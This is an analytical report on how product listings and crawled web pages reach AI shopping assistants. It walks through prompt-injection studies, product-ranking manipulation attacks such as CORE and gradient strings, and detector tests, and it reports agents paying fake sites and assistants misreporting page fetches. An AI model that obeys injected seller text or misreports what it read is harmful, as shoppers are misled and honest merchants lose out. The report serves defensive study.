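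Shopify's sample results contain descriptions in HTML, image descriptions, tags, prices and customer ratings. Shopify's *Storefront Catalog extension* adds the description of each collection a product belongs to. An edit to the description of Larkfield's "Small kitchens" collection could therefore appear with every kettle in that collection, even if nobody had changed the kettles' own records.

The agent has to supply the address of a profile that describes its capabilities, but it doesn't need an API key, a secret code that identifies an approved user. Shopify's *About Catalogs* has the same requirement for Global Catalog, a second interface that searches products from many merchants. These catalog tools only retrieve data, so an agent can't use them to rewrite Larkfield's descriptions. But Larkfield has little control over how an outside agent handles a suspicious sentence, because another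 company chose the model and its defences.

Shopify uses AI to infer some of the fields in catalog results, and warns that their accuracy can vary. An agent may therefore read a statement about the kettle that neither Northmoor nor Larkfield wrote. Shopify's documentation lists which fields are inferred, so developers can give them less weight.

Agents may keep titles and descriptions for up to 24 hours, but prices and availability for only 10 minutes. If Larkfield corrects the kettle's price and description at noon, an agent that follows these rules must stop using the old price by 12:10 but could use the old description until just before noon the next day. The limits are terms of use, so they don't protect against a developer who ignores them.

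### Finding the copy to correct

Larkfield's staff may first notice a problem in the chatbot's answers. Shopify's own chatbot, the Inbox agent, answers from product details, store policies, pages and the Knowledge Base. Shopify's *Managing customer conversations* explains that staff can review completed conversations and edit or rate responses. The edits and ratings serve as feedback for future answers but don't change the source text. If the kettle's description still includes the claim of a 60-second boil, staff have to edit the description itself.

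Even that edit may not last. According to Lightspeed's *Understanding product syncing with the Shopify integration*, the company's checkout system for physical shops sends product information to Shopify, replacing what is there, whenever staff save a product in Lightspeed and also after a sale, a refund or a stock count.

If an employee deletes the false claim in Shopify at 10:00 and a customer buys the kettle in Larkfield's physical shop at 10:20, the sale could restore the old description, even though nobody edited it. Lightspeed lists titles and descriptions as syncing in both directions, so the correction may reach its system before the sale. Lightspeed still strongly recommends that shops manage product data only in Lightspeed. If the text comes from Northmoor through Collective, Larkfield can ask Northmoor to correct it, or turn off syncing for descriptions and maintain its own version.

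## Crawled web pages: text that no one submitted for review

Larkfield can correct the copies of the kettle's description that it controls, but an assistant may also read about the kettle on a blog, in a forum or on a rival shop's website, where Larkfield's staff can't edit anything. The people who write those pages need no merchant account and don't send their text to any platform. Instead, a program called a crawler visits the pages and saves copies of them.

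### How a web page gets into an answer

Some assistants search an index that crawlers filled in advance, which may belong to the assistant's developer or to a separate search company. An edit to a page reaches that index only after the crawler's next visit. Other assistants fetch a page when the shopper asks a question, for example because the shopper pasted in its address, and the model may read a sentence that someone added a minute earlier. The text can change without anyone submitting it again, as with the PDF manuals that Google fetches from a merchant's server.

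An assistant may misreport what it has read. For Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, a tester put a review of made-up earbuds on a web page in June 2026 and asked 12 consumer assistants about it. Each assistant got its own copy of the page at a secret address, so the tester could see from the server's log that nine had fetched theirs. Perplexity fetched its copy twice and both times said it couldn't retrieve the page. Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot answered without ever fetching theirs, and Copilot recommended a real product with a similar name.

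The page also contained an instruction, hidden from human visitors, telling assistants to praise the earbuds. Mistral's assistant followed it, and three others warned the user about it. Eleven of the 12 assistants were tested only once, so the test doesn't establish how often any of them would follow the instruction. But it confirms that hidden text on a live page can affect an assistant's answer about a product.

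### Structured data

Web pages often describe their contents twice, once for people and once for software. The version for software, called structured data, labels each value so that a program doesn't have to work out from the layout which number is the price. Most sites take the labels from schema.org, a shared vocabulary that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched in 2011. Sites commonly write the data in a format called JSON-LD, in a block of the page's code that browsers don't display.

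Larkfield's page for the kettle might include these values:

| Label | Value | Room for arbitrary sentences? |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Northmoor kettle, 1.7 litres | Some |
| Description | Several sentences about noise, materials and cleaning | Yes |
| Price | 34.00 | No |
| Availability | In stock | No |
| Average rating | 4.6 | No |
| Review | The text of a customer's review | Yes |

Whoever controls the page writes all of these, including the rating and the review, which on Amazon come from the marketplace and its customers. A format check can't show whether the price is right or whether the reviewer exists.

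*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes a site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site's JSON-LD named the real company's web domain as the publisher. Zscaler warns that some AI agents may give structured fields like this more weight than ordinary page text, though this varies between agents. The page's author writes these fields too, so their tidy format doesn't make them more trustworthy.

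### Text in the file but not on the screen

A web server sends a page as a file of text and code. The browser uses the code to draw the page, but it doesn't display comments, structured data or the HTTP headers, which are short technical notes sent with the page. Style rules can also hide ordinary text, for example by giving it the same colour as the background or placing it beyond the edge of the screen. A crawler that extracts text from the file without applying those rules collects the hidden text along with the rest.

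Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how much text aimed at AI systems is invisible in this way. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection across 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Tutorials and news articles also contain these phrases, so reviewers sorted the matches, checking similar ones in groups. Including further examples from two services that scan internet servers, the team confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

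About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never display. These included 1,996 in structured data, most of them in JSON-LD written for search engines. Another 4,608 were in parts of the page that a browser could display. The team opened those pages in a real browser in January 2026 and checked the size, colour and position of the text. By then, 1,669 of these had disappeared or were on pages that wouldn't load. Of the 2,939 that remained, visitors could see 236, or 8%.

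The team also tested whether models follow such text. They gave 13 models the same 100 pages, each with a different injection, and asked for a summary. Every model received each page in four forms, for 1,300 runs per form.

| Form of the page | Model followed the injection | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text with the code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Page code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page as the browser builds it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
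| Everything the server sent, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the riskiest form because it keeps no sign that someone hid a sentence. This is the form that Clearly, the shop chatbot, uses to index product descriptions. The low figure for the server's full response is partly misleading, since many of those inputs were too long for the model and produced no usable answer. The snapshot is a fairer comparison because it had few failures, and its rate was less than a third of plain text's. Most of the injections in the collection aimed to disrupt software or keep it away, so these rates don't predict how often a model would follow an instruction to recommend a kettle.

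### How common it is, and who writes it

In the Common Crawl part of the study, the team found injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. This count is a minimum because a search for known English phrases misses new wording, other languages and text inside pictures. A site can also send a crawler a harmless page and show the hostile version only to AI agents.

For each injection, the researchers worked out who had put it there:

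| Author | Injections | Pages | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Someone whose content the site hosts, such as an employer with a job advertisement | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| A visitor writing in a comment, forum or social media post | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Sites with hosted content resemble marketplaces, because each site carries text from many independent writers. This group had 82 affected pages per site, compared with 42 for site operators. An assistant that trusts or blocks whole sites would handle this group badly, because most writers on those sites may have done nothing wrong.

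Across all sources, Khodayari and colleagues classed only 1,040 injections, about 7% of the total, as promoting content or products. These appeared on 35 sites. Many more injections told the software to produce nonsense or told it not to copy the page. Of the affected Common Crawl pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in that copy. Injections may therefore remain for a long time if a platform relies on site owners to remove them.

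Google also scanned Common Crawl and published its findings in April 2026. Its researchers searched for known phrases, had Gemini judge whether the text was out of place on the page, and then reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, and text from businesses trying to get assistants to promote them over competitors. One of the business texts seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but does not give the number of pages. It uses "malicious" for data theft and destruction and puts self-promotion in a separate category, so the increase may not apply to seller-written text.

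Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied pages recorded by its own security products. Its *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, describes 12 live cases and gives percentages for a larger collection whose size it doesn't publish. Text in plain view was the most common method in that collection, at 37.8%. That is far above its share in the Common Crawl study, where about half of all injections were in HTTP headers, but the two collections come from different sources. People may still miss text in plain view. For example, one site imitating a betting company put its instruction in the page footer.

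### Zscaler's two campaigns

Zscaler found two groups of attackers using injected text for fraud, and its *CXO Monthly Roundup* (2026) lists the findings among the company's July research. In one campaign, the attackers set up a fake documentation website for a piece of programming software. They filled the page with search terms so that it would rank well when a developer, or an AI agent working for one, looked for help with an error. Text in the JSON-LD and in a hidden part of the page presented a $3 licence as the normal way to fix the error. Human visitors also saw payment options.

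To test the page, Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it with 26 language models in a closed environment without real money. Four models made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. To measure the largest possible exposure, the researchers gave the agent no spending limit and instructed it to operate independently. In ChatGPT's checkout, by contrast, the shopper has to confirm a purchase, and so would have the chance to refuse. The attackers' cryptocurrency account had received money, but in larger amounts than this page asked for, so those payments do not prove that the page deceived anyone.

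The other campaign imitated DeBank. Its hidden text told models to treat the fake site as the official one and rank it first. Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked the same 26 models which sites they trusted.

| What the model was given | Models that accepted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the official one | None |
| The fake site and other pages, without the official address | GPT-5.4 |
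| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

No model made the mistake when it could compare the two sites. This suggests that a shop's assistant should retrieve the manufacturer's page alongside any outside page that makes claims about a product. The comparison is less useful when the assistant can't confidently identify a small brand's website.

### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already typed in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these requests also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. It reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. These were ordinary companies rather than fraudsters. Microsoft traced the practice to free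 tools that add such buttons to a website. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

The text reaches the assistant only when the visitor clicks the button, without a crawler. It arrives as the visitor's own request, so marking retrieved web text as untrusted wouldn't stop it. The effect could also last longer, because many assistants keep a memory, a list of facts about the user that they carry from one conversation to the next. If a kettle maker's button added an entry, the shopper might get a biased recommendation weeks later. Removing the button from the website wouldn't remove the entry, and the shopper would have to find it in the assistant's settings and delete it.

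Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how many succeeded. It says results varied between assistants, and that some previously reported behaviour no longer worked in Copilot.

### No documented case in a genuine shop listing

None of these investigations documents a live injection in a product listing on a genuine shop or marketplace. Zscaler found a fake software page and a fake cryptocurrency service, and Microsoft names industries such as finance, health and legal services, but not retail.

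The closest cases are in Unit 42's report:

| Page | What the injected text was for | How it differs from a shop listing |
|---|---|---|
| Running shoes at $45 | Making an AI agent buy them | The seller was fake |
| "Military glasses" with a false discount and invented comments | Getting past an AI system that checks advertisements | The page was a scam advertisement |
| A spa in Costa Rica | Making assistants write only positive reviews | The business sells a service on its own website |

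The running-shoe site is also on Zscaler's list of sites connected to the payment campaign, so adding the two companies' findings together would count it twice. The page with the glasses contained 24 separate injection attempts, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against an advertisement checker in use.

Genuine cases may still exist. Khodayari and colleagues found higher rates of injection on shopping sites than on most others, even among some of the more popular ones. They mention marketplace listings as an example of hosted content, but don't name the affected sites for ethical reasons. Common Crawl also doesn't cover product feeds, shops' internal fields or pages behind a login. Nobody outside the platforms can search those places, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none exist there.

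### What carries over from web search

Long before language models existed, website owners filled pages with invisible keywords to rank higher in search results, and search engines developed controls against it. According to Search Engine Journal, hidden instructions may now affect what a model concludes about a company, whereas hidden keywords affect where a page ranks.

| Control in web search | Use against text aimed at a model |
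|---|---|
| Comparing a page's code with what visitors see | Finds hidden instructions but not visible ones |
| Ignoring fields that site owners abuse | Works for comments and headers, but not for descriptions that the assistant needs |
| Giving less credit for each repeated word | Helps little, since one sentence may be enough |
| Judging a site by the links it gets from others | Keeps some unknown sites out of the results |
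| Demoting or removing offenders | Works only while the assistant depends on that index |

Comparing a page's text with what visitors see is the check that carries over best to crawled pages. Google's search rules prohibit hidden text and require structured data to match the visible page. An assistant's developer could apply the same test before indexing and drop any sentence that a visitor wouldn't see. This would also remove some legitimate text, such as image descriptions for blind visitors or text that appears only when someone opens a menu. The test also has to run again whenever the page changes, and an assistant that fetches a page live has only seconds to run it.

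Search engines have dropped whole fields too. Google announced in 2009 that its web ranking ignored the keywords tag, a line in the page's code where owners listed their own search terms. The developer of an assistant that answers questions about kettles can likewise remove HTTP headers and code comments and lose almost nothing.

Links and penalties help keep bad pages out of the first selection, but they offer no protection once a bad page is selected, as when Zscaler's fake documentation reached the top of the search results. A shopper who pastes an address into a chat skips that selection. Text in a review or hosted listing also benefits from the reputation of the site it appears on, whoever wrote it.

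Hidden keywords could win a page an undeserved place in search results, but they couldn't change the text of the other results. An assistant puts several pages into one context, where an instruction on one page may affect how the model describes products from all the others. Ranking controls weren't designed to prevent this effect, so a developer has to limit it after retrieval, when the model reads the pages together.

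## An experiment on whether altered listings survive product search

An instruction in a listing can affect an answer only if the search returns that listing. Several researchers measured such attacks on shopping assistants without running a search. They gave a language model the altered record alongside its competitors and counted how often the model recommended that product. Yin and colleagues included the search. They altered product records from Amazon, rebuilt the index and checked how many of those records still reached the model.

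### Earlier tests without a search

In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) invented ten coffee machines and listed them in a prompt for Llama-2, an openly available model, along with a user's request for an affordable machine. The model almost never recommended one of the machines, which cost $199. The researchers then used a program to select a string of characters based on the model's internal values, and added the string to that machine's record. It made little sense to a human reader, but after it was added, the model usually recommended that machine first.

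That result depended on the order of the records. When the researchers shuffled the list, a string prepared for one fixed order improved the machine's rank in about 40% of 200 runs and made no difference in almost all the others. A string prepared on shuffled lists worked much more often.

An attacker needs a full copy of the model to use this method, but Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) needed only the model's answers in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*. They collected manufacturers' web pages for eight products in each of 50 categories and tried to promote the lowest-ranked product in each. A second language model wrote text for that product's page and revised it based on the resulting ranking. The first product in an answer scored eight points, the next seven, and so on. The added text raised the promoted products' average score by 3.38 points on GPT-3.5 Turbo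 and by 5.00 on the more capable GPT-4 Turbo.

The team also tested the text written for GPT-4 Turbo on a model from the search company Perplexity that can fetch web pages. The average gain was smaller, at 2.89 points. But the team gave the model the addresses of the pages, so it didn't have to find them.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, used real product data and newer models. They chose 200 products in each of 15 categories, searched Amazon for each product and saved the first ten results. They always tried to promote the tenth. Without any added text, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3 never put that product in their top five, because they mostly kept Amazon's order. With the most effective added text, it came first in 80.3% of trials and in the top three in 86.6%.

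Jin and colleagues' method, CORE, can produce text that imitates either a shopper's reasoning or a customer's review. They present it as a way to help small businesses whose products appear too far down in search results. However, the review version describes a purchase that nobody made. It would also break Amazon's ban on reviews in listing text, though Amazon could enforce the ban only if someone noticed the text.

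The experiment also included strings like Kumar and Lakkaraju's. These put the product first in only about a third of trials, and software could easily flag them. On a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is, ordinary listings scored about 30 and the strings scored between 1,000 and 2,000. The review form scored close to an ordinary listing.

### How an edit changes a record's place in the search

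All these tests assume that the search would still find the record after the edit. But the added text becomes part of what the search compares with the shopper's question. The effect is easy to calculate for BM25, the scoring rule for word indexes. With common settings, one word of the question adds this much to a record's score:

w × f × 2.2 ÷ (f + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × L ÷ A))

Here w is higher for rarer words, f is the number of times the record contains the word, L is the record's length, and A is the average record length in the index.

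Northmoor's kettle has 104 words in its title and bullet points. Suppose this is also the average length, the record contains "kettle" twice, and w is 1. The word then adds 1.38 to the record's score. Adding 100 words without "kettle" lowers this to 1.08, a loss of 21%. If those 100 words include "kettle" twice, it rises to 1.45 instead. An edit can therefore hide a record from the search or make it easier to find.

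An embedding index has no such simple formula, but an edit can raise or lower a record's rank there too. Pfrommer and colleagues gave some evidence that their edits did little harm. The median similarity between a page and its altered version was 0.93, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. The median for pairs of different pages was 0.47. But those pairs came from the whole collection, which ranges from lipstick to lawn mowers, while a kettle competes mainly with other kettles. If twenty kettles have nearly the same score for a question, even a small change can move one of them down several places.

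### How Yin and colleagues tested the whole search

Yin and colleagues used ESCI, a public collection of Amazon product searches in which people have labelled each product as an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. They drew two samples of 200 searches from those with at least 40 labelled products, one for a BM25 word index and one for an embedding index. The samples shared 55 searches. They left out product descriptions because almost half the products had none.

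The experiment used the pipeline described earlier, which retrieves ten records, keeps five and recommends three. Its language model was Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters.

In each run, Yin and colleagues altered one product's listing. The reranker had originally ranked that product either sixth or tenth, and the generator received only the top five, so the product would not have reached it without the edit. They tested seven methods, which fall into three families by the access an attacker needs.

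| Family | Access the attacker needs | Methods tested |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed override text | A way to edit the record | One |
| Text refined by a language model | The same, plus repeated looks at the target system's answers | Two forms of CORE and Pfrommer and colleagues' tree search |
| Gradient-based strings | A full copy of the model, including its internal values | STS, RAF and SRP |

A gradient measures how much a small change in the input would change the model's output, and an attacker needs the model's internal values to calculate it. STS is Kumar and Lakkaraju's method. Each method was used to alter 800 records, for a total of 5,600.

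Three measures follow a record through the search:

- Retrieval survival is the share of altered records that remain among the retriever's ten.
- Reranker exposure is the share that the reranker puts in its first five and so passes to the generator.
- Generation success is the share whose title appears among the three recommendations.

The team calculated all three as shares of the same starting group. The reranker receives only records that survive retrieval, and the generator receives only those the reranker passes on, so no share can be larger than the one before it. With the word index and CORE's reasoning form, for example, 182 of 200 records survived retrieval, 125 of those reached the generator, and the generator recommended 96. The success rate is the product of the pass rates at the three stages, 91% × 69% × 77%, or 48%.

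For comparison, the team repeated each test the old way. They kept the altered record in its original place in the list, regardless of how the edit would have changed its search score, and ran only the reranker and the generator. The last column of the next table gives the results of this fixed-list test.

### Results for products in tenth place

These figures are averages over the two indexes, for products that started in tenth place.

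| Added text | Survived retrieval | Reached the generator | Recommended | Recommended in the fixed-list test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed override text | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% | 43.5% |
| CORE, review form | 92.3% | 61.3% | 46.8% | 55.0% |
| CORE, reasoning form | 94.8% | 67.5% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Tree search | 88.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% | 56.8% |
| STS | 71.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| RAF | 76.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
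| SRP | 76.8% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

On average, 79.9% of the altered records survived retrieval. The fixed override text did worst because it was the same for every product and unrelated to the shopper's search, which made the record a weaker match. Its success rate was about two-thirds lower with the full search than in the fixed-list test. Product search is therefore an unintended defence against an attacker who can only paste the same text into every listing.

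The full search reduced the success rate much less for text that a language model had refined, because this text stayed close to what the shopper wanted. The tree search method's success rate fell by 16.5 percentage points, mostly because the reranker now left more of its records outside the top five. The reasoning form of CORE did better with the full search than without it, because its text repeats the shopper's query several times. It succeeded in 59% of cases with the embedding index and 48% with the word index. For the other methods, the choice of index made no consistent difference on the 55 shared queries.

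A second experiment supports the same conclusion. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field, lists a preprint by Kim and colleagues in which rewriting aimed at later stages made retrieval and reranking worse. That test did not use a commercial system either.

Yin and colleagues conclude that gradient-based attacks largely fail before they reach the generator. But their figures suggest that these attacks hardly work even when they do reach it. In the fixed-list test, the team gave all ten records directly to the generator, with the altered one last, and the model recommended products with gradient-based strings in only 1.0% to 2.2% of cases. A search step before the generator would therefore have had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

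The team's explanation is that the strings had been optimised for a generator rather than a reranker. This doesn't fit RAF well, because *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a way to influence a language model that reranks products. The strings may instead work poorly on Qwen3-8B or with the settings used here. For example, the team ran STS for 1,000 steps instead of the original 2,000 to save computing time, although the extra steps rarely helped in a sample of 50 searches. Either way, the results are better evidence that these attacks were weak on this model than that product search stops them.

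The search also explains little of the gap between these results and those of Jin and colleagues, who got the product into the top three in 86.6% of trials. In Yin and colleagues' fixed-list test, where retrieval could not remove a record, the two forms of CORE did so in 55.0% and 49.5% of trials. Adding the full search lowered one figure by about 8 points and raised the other by 4. Most of the gap must come from other differences between the experiments, such as the models and the product data.

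### Why reranking helped the attacker

On average, the reranker helped hostile records. Yin and colleagues held the retrieved lists fixed and passed all ten records to the generator, either reranked or in their original order. Reranking raised the average success rate by 16.5 percentage points overall, and by 25.5 points for the override text and the refined texts.

The same added text can also influence a reranker that is a language model. The reranker moved many altered records from tenth place towards the front, and the generator tends to choose records near the front.

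Passing only the first five records to the generator reversed 4.6 of the 16.5 points. Some altered records had moved up only to sixth through ninth place, so they no longer reached the generator. The tree search lost 17 points this way. The override text lost only half a point, because the reranker usually put records containing it either in the first five or far below them.

In the end-to-end test, CORE's review and reasoning text helped more at the reranker, where it moved records from tenth place into the first five, than at the generator. A generator that picked three of its five records at random would recommend each one 60% of the time. The actual generator recommended 76% of the records that reached it with review text and 79% of those with reasoning text. The tree search got fewer of its records past the reranker, but the generator recommended 94% of those that got through.

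A developer could remove the language model from the reranking stage, but shoppers would get somewhat worse results. On unaltered records, the reranker raised the score for the first five results from 0.61 to 0.68 with the word index, and from 0.68 to 0.72 with the embedding index. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the order of the results agrees with the human labels.

Changing the order of the candidates might take fewer resources. When the team moved the same altered record from sixth to tenth place in the reranker's input, its chance of ranking in the top three rose by 16 to 35 percentage points for the override and refined texts. In the generator's input, the same move lowered the record's chance of being recommended by 2 to 14 points. A developer could rerank the candidates in several random orders and combine the results, although the team did not test this as a defence.

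### Products just outside the first five

The results look different for products that started in sixth place, one short of reaching the generator.

| Added text | Recommended with the full search | Recommended in the fixed-list test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed override text | 29.0% | 45.3% |
| CORE, review form | 66.3% | 58.0% |
| CORE, reasoning form | 69.5% | 56.0% |
| Tree search | 56.3% | 56.0% |
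| Gradient-based strings, average of three | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| All seven methods | 33.1% | 32.9% |

Retrieval still removed 11.5% of the altered records, but the average success rate hardly changed. For products in tenth place, the success rate had fallen from 30.0% to 22.7%. The fixed-list test therefore overstated the danger for products far down the list and for the override text, but understated the danger from CORE for products just below the cutoff. Sellers of those products, such as a kettle that usually ranks sixth, may well be the most tempted to alter their listings.

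CORE text strongly changed the ranking both of products the annotators had labelled an exact match and of those they had labelled irrelevant. The tree search was much less effective for irrelevant products.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of matching the search better. Yin and colleagues did not test honest rewrites, such as adding "quiet" to the listing for a kettle that really is quiet. Since the reasoning form gained from repeating the shopper's words, an honest edit might have achieved part of the same rise. Testing a third version of each record, with an accurate description of the same length, would show how large that part is.

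### A detector trained on known attacks

The team also tested guard models, which are separate classifiers that label a text as dangerous or safe. The team scored each guard by F1, which combines precision (P), the share of alarms that are correct, and recall (R), the share of altered records that the guard flags. F1 is 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R), so it is high only if both are high.

None of the three ready-made guards was reliable. Prompt Guard 2, a small model from Meta, raised no false alarms and reached an F1 of 95.6% on the override text, but missed almost all the text from CORE and the tree search. The only other good result among the three was on STS. The two forms of CORE, the most successful attacks, got past all three guards.

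Yin and colleagues then trained Prompt Guard further on altered and honest records from 104 searches. They tested it on an equal mix of altered and honest records from other searches. They report an F1 of 97.3% in their introduction, but the average in their results is 96.9%. Prompt Guard still missed some altered records, including about 15% of those with RAF strings, as calculated from the published rates.

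Hostile records would make up less than half of a real catalog, so the team also ran the guard on search results with about nine honest records for each altered one. F1 fell to 81.2%, and about 29% of the alarms were false. The team attributes this to the larger number of honest records rather than to an oversensitive guard. The larger number explains most of the change, but the guard also seems to have flagged a higher share of honest records, about 4% compared with about 3% before.

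The share of false alarms grows as hostile text becomes rarer. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 listings, of which 100 contain hostile text. If the guard finds 95% of the hostile listings and wrongly flags 4% of the honest ones, it raises 95 correct alarms and almost 4,000 false ones. Staff would check about 43 flagged listings for each hostile one they found. The marketplace could use the guard to choose listings for review, but automatically removing every flagged listing would take down thousands of honest ones.

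The guard's training data also included all seven attack methods, an advantage it would lack in use. The test therefore shows that the guard can detect familiar methods on unfamiliar products, but not that it would detect a new method. The team could test this by training it on six methods and testing it on the seventh. An attacker could also change the style of the text, or have a language model revise it until the guard no longer flagged it. The high score may partly reflect the shared layout of the CORE texts, which came from one example for each form.

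*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes training the reranker instead of adding a guard. The training pairs each rewritten document with its original and teaches the reranker to prefer the original. It also pairs the rewritten document with another honest document that answers the same question, so the reranker doesn't learn only to compare two versions of one text. This method would produce no alarms for staff to check, but it still needs examples of known rewriting. It might also lower the rank of an honest seller who improved a poor description.

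### Conditions in a real shop

Yin and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B because it ranks products well and because earlier work had found it vulnerable to injected text. The same model also refined the CORE texts, so those attacks could be fitted to it. The success rates may therefore be higher than on other models, and larger current models may react quite differently. However, the attack in Pfrommer and colleagues' test worked better on GPT-4 Turbo than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is a reason not to assume that a more capable model is safer.

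A real seller would also find it harder to refine the text. CORE allowed up to five attempts per product and checked the new ranking after each one. On ChatGPT, through a feed that updates once a day, five attempts would take at least five days, and other sellers' listings would change in the meantime. The seller could practise on another model first, but the text might then work less well on the real assistant. Pfrommer and colleagues saw this drop when they moved their text to Perplexity's model.

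Product search in a shop rarely depends on text alone. Yin and colleagues name customer ratings, reviews, brand reputation and past sales as signals that an attacker can't easily forge, and a shop may also count clicks. Their test used none of these, so a new seller with no sales would probably do worse in practice. But an established seller keeps its sales record after editing a listing, and so does a thief using that seller's account, as in the case of Brightwell. For these attackers, the extra signals might even make up for the places they lose in the search results by adding text.

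How an index stores records also matters. The test treated each record as one text, so added words diluted everything else in it. Many systems instead split a record into passages. If a search matches the passage about noise and the software then fetches the whole record, a hostile sentence in another passage reaches the model without affecting the search. This is an inference from how such systems work, and the experiment did not test it.

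Retrieval can filter out a record only when enough others compete with it. Yin and colleagues chose searches with at least 40 labelled products, but Larkfield might sell only six kettles. If its chatbot retrieves ten records for a question about kettles, all six will normally be among them, even if someone has badly altered one. If the chatbot then passes five records to the generator, the reranker leaves out only one kettle.

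## Tests of how models respond to seller text they have retrieved

In a shop that sells only six kettles, nearly every kettle record reaches the model, so the answer depends mostly on how the model treats the text. Three tests published in 2026 put hostile or misleading product text where a model was certain or very likely to read it. One found that telling a model to recommend a product can make the model recommend it less.

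### One altered review among forty documents

In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave language models 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds, edited from real blog reviews and product pages, and asked the models to recommend two products. Paeng put all 40 directly into the context, so the test omits the search step, where Yin and colleagues found that some altered records drop out.

Paeng tried to promote the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3, earbuds with competitive specifications from a little-known brand. When Paeng asked GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 for earbuds without supplying any documents, neither model's answers included the product in 100 attempts. Four of the 40 documents covered it. Paeng altered one of these, a blog review, by adding instructions for the model to recommend the earbuds, which made the review about 10% longer.

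Other versions of the review separated the instruction from ordinary persuasion. One had no instruction but included an emotional account of using the earbuds, signs that the product was new and an unfounded claim that it was the best. Another kept the instruction and made the review three times as long. The last used all of these and a sensational opening. Paeng tested seven models between February and May 2026, with 50 or 100 runs for each version. The table gives the share of runs in which the model recommended the Edifier earbuds.

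| Model | Original review | Persuasion only | Instruction only | Instruction in a longer review | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 52% | 67% |
| GPT-5-nano | 32% | 82% | Not reported | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 44% | 88% | Not reported | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24% | 50% | Not reported | 82% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 24% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
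| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 14% | 0% |

Every altered version raised the figure on the four OpenAI models. On Claude Sonnet and Opus, persuasion alone raised it, but every version with the instruction lowered it. The instruction by itself hardly changed the figure on Haiku.

Earlier experiments could easily have missed such a fall. Jin and colleagues, for example, always promoted a product that their models never put in the top five, so its position could only improve. The Edifier earbuds started high enough on Opus to fall a long way.

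GPT-4o-mini and Opus differed most clearly: the instruction alone added 23 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and took away 46 for Opus. The evidence for Sonnet is weaker, because its count fell from 13 to 4 out of 50 runs. For the three GPT-5 models, Paeng reports the instruction's effect only in combination with a longer review, so some of the increase may come from the extra product information.

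None of the Claude models refused to answer. Sonnet and Opus gave the two places to other products, mostly Apple, Samsung and Sony earbuds. The recommendation would look ordinary to a shopper.

### Whether one bad document harms the good ones

Opus might have recommended the Edifier earbuds less often because it ignored the altered review and so had fewer reasons to recommend them. To test this, Paeng replaced the review with one of Sennheiser earbuds, leaving three unaltered Edifier documents. Opus then recommended the Edifier earbuds in 28% of runs. Losing the review therefore explains 26 points of the 46-point drop. The other 20 points suggest that the instruction also reduced the effect of the three unaltered documents.

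Sonnet's results don't show this additional loss. It recommended the earbuds in 8% of runs both with the review removed and with the instruction present, which is consistent with it disregarding the altered review. The evidence that one document can damage a whole brand comes mainly from Opus.

Paeng repeated the test on two better-known products, using the full combination of changes. On Opus, recommendations of Apple's AirPods Pro 3 fell from 76% to 42%. Recommendations of Samsung's Galaxy Buds3 Pro fell from 34% to 20% on Opus and rose from 28% to 40% on Sonnet, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

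When the altered document was about AirPods, the Edifier earbuds stayed at 46%, close to their usual 54%, so Opus had not started distrusting the whole collection. Paeng hypothesizes that the model treats the instruction as a safety violation and then penalizes the brand it names, but a simpler reaction to the brand's name appearing beside suspicious text would produce the same figures.

The test shows that particular models differ, but it doesn't identify the training step that caused the difference. Paeng calls the Claude models "safety-trained" and links the suppression to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models on a written set of principles. But OpenAI also trains its models for safety, and the two companies' models differ in many other ways. Haiku is also a Claude model, but it didn't show the same effect as Sonnet and Opus.

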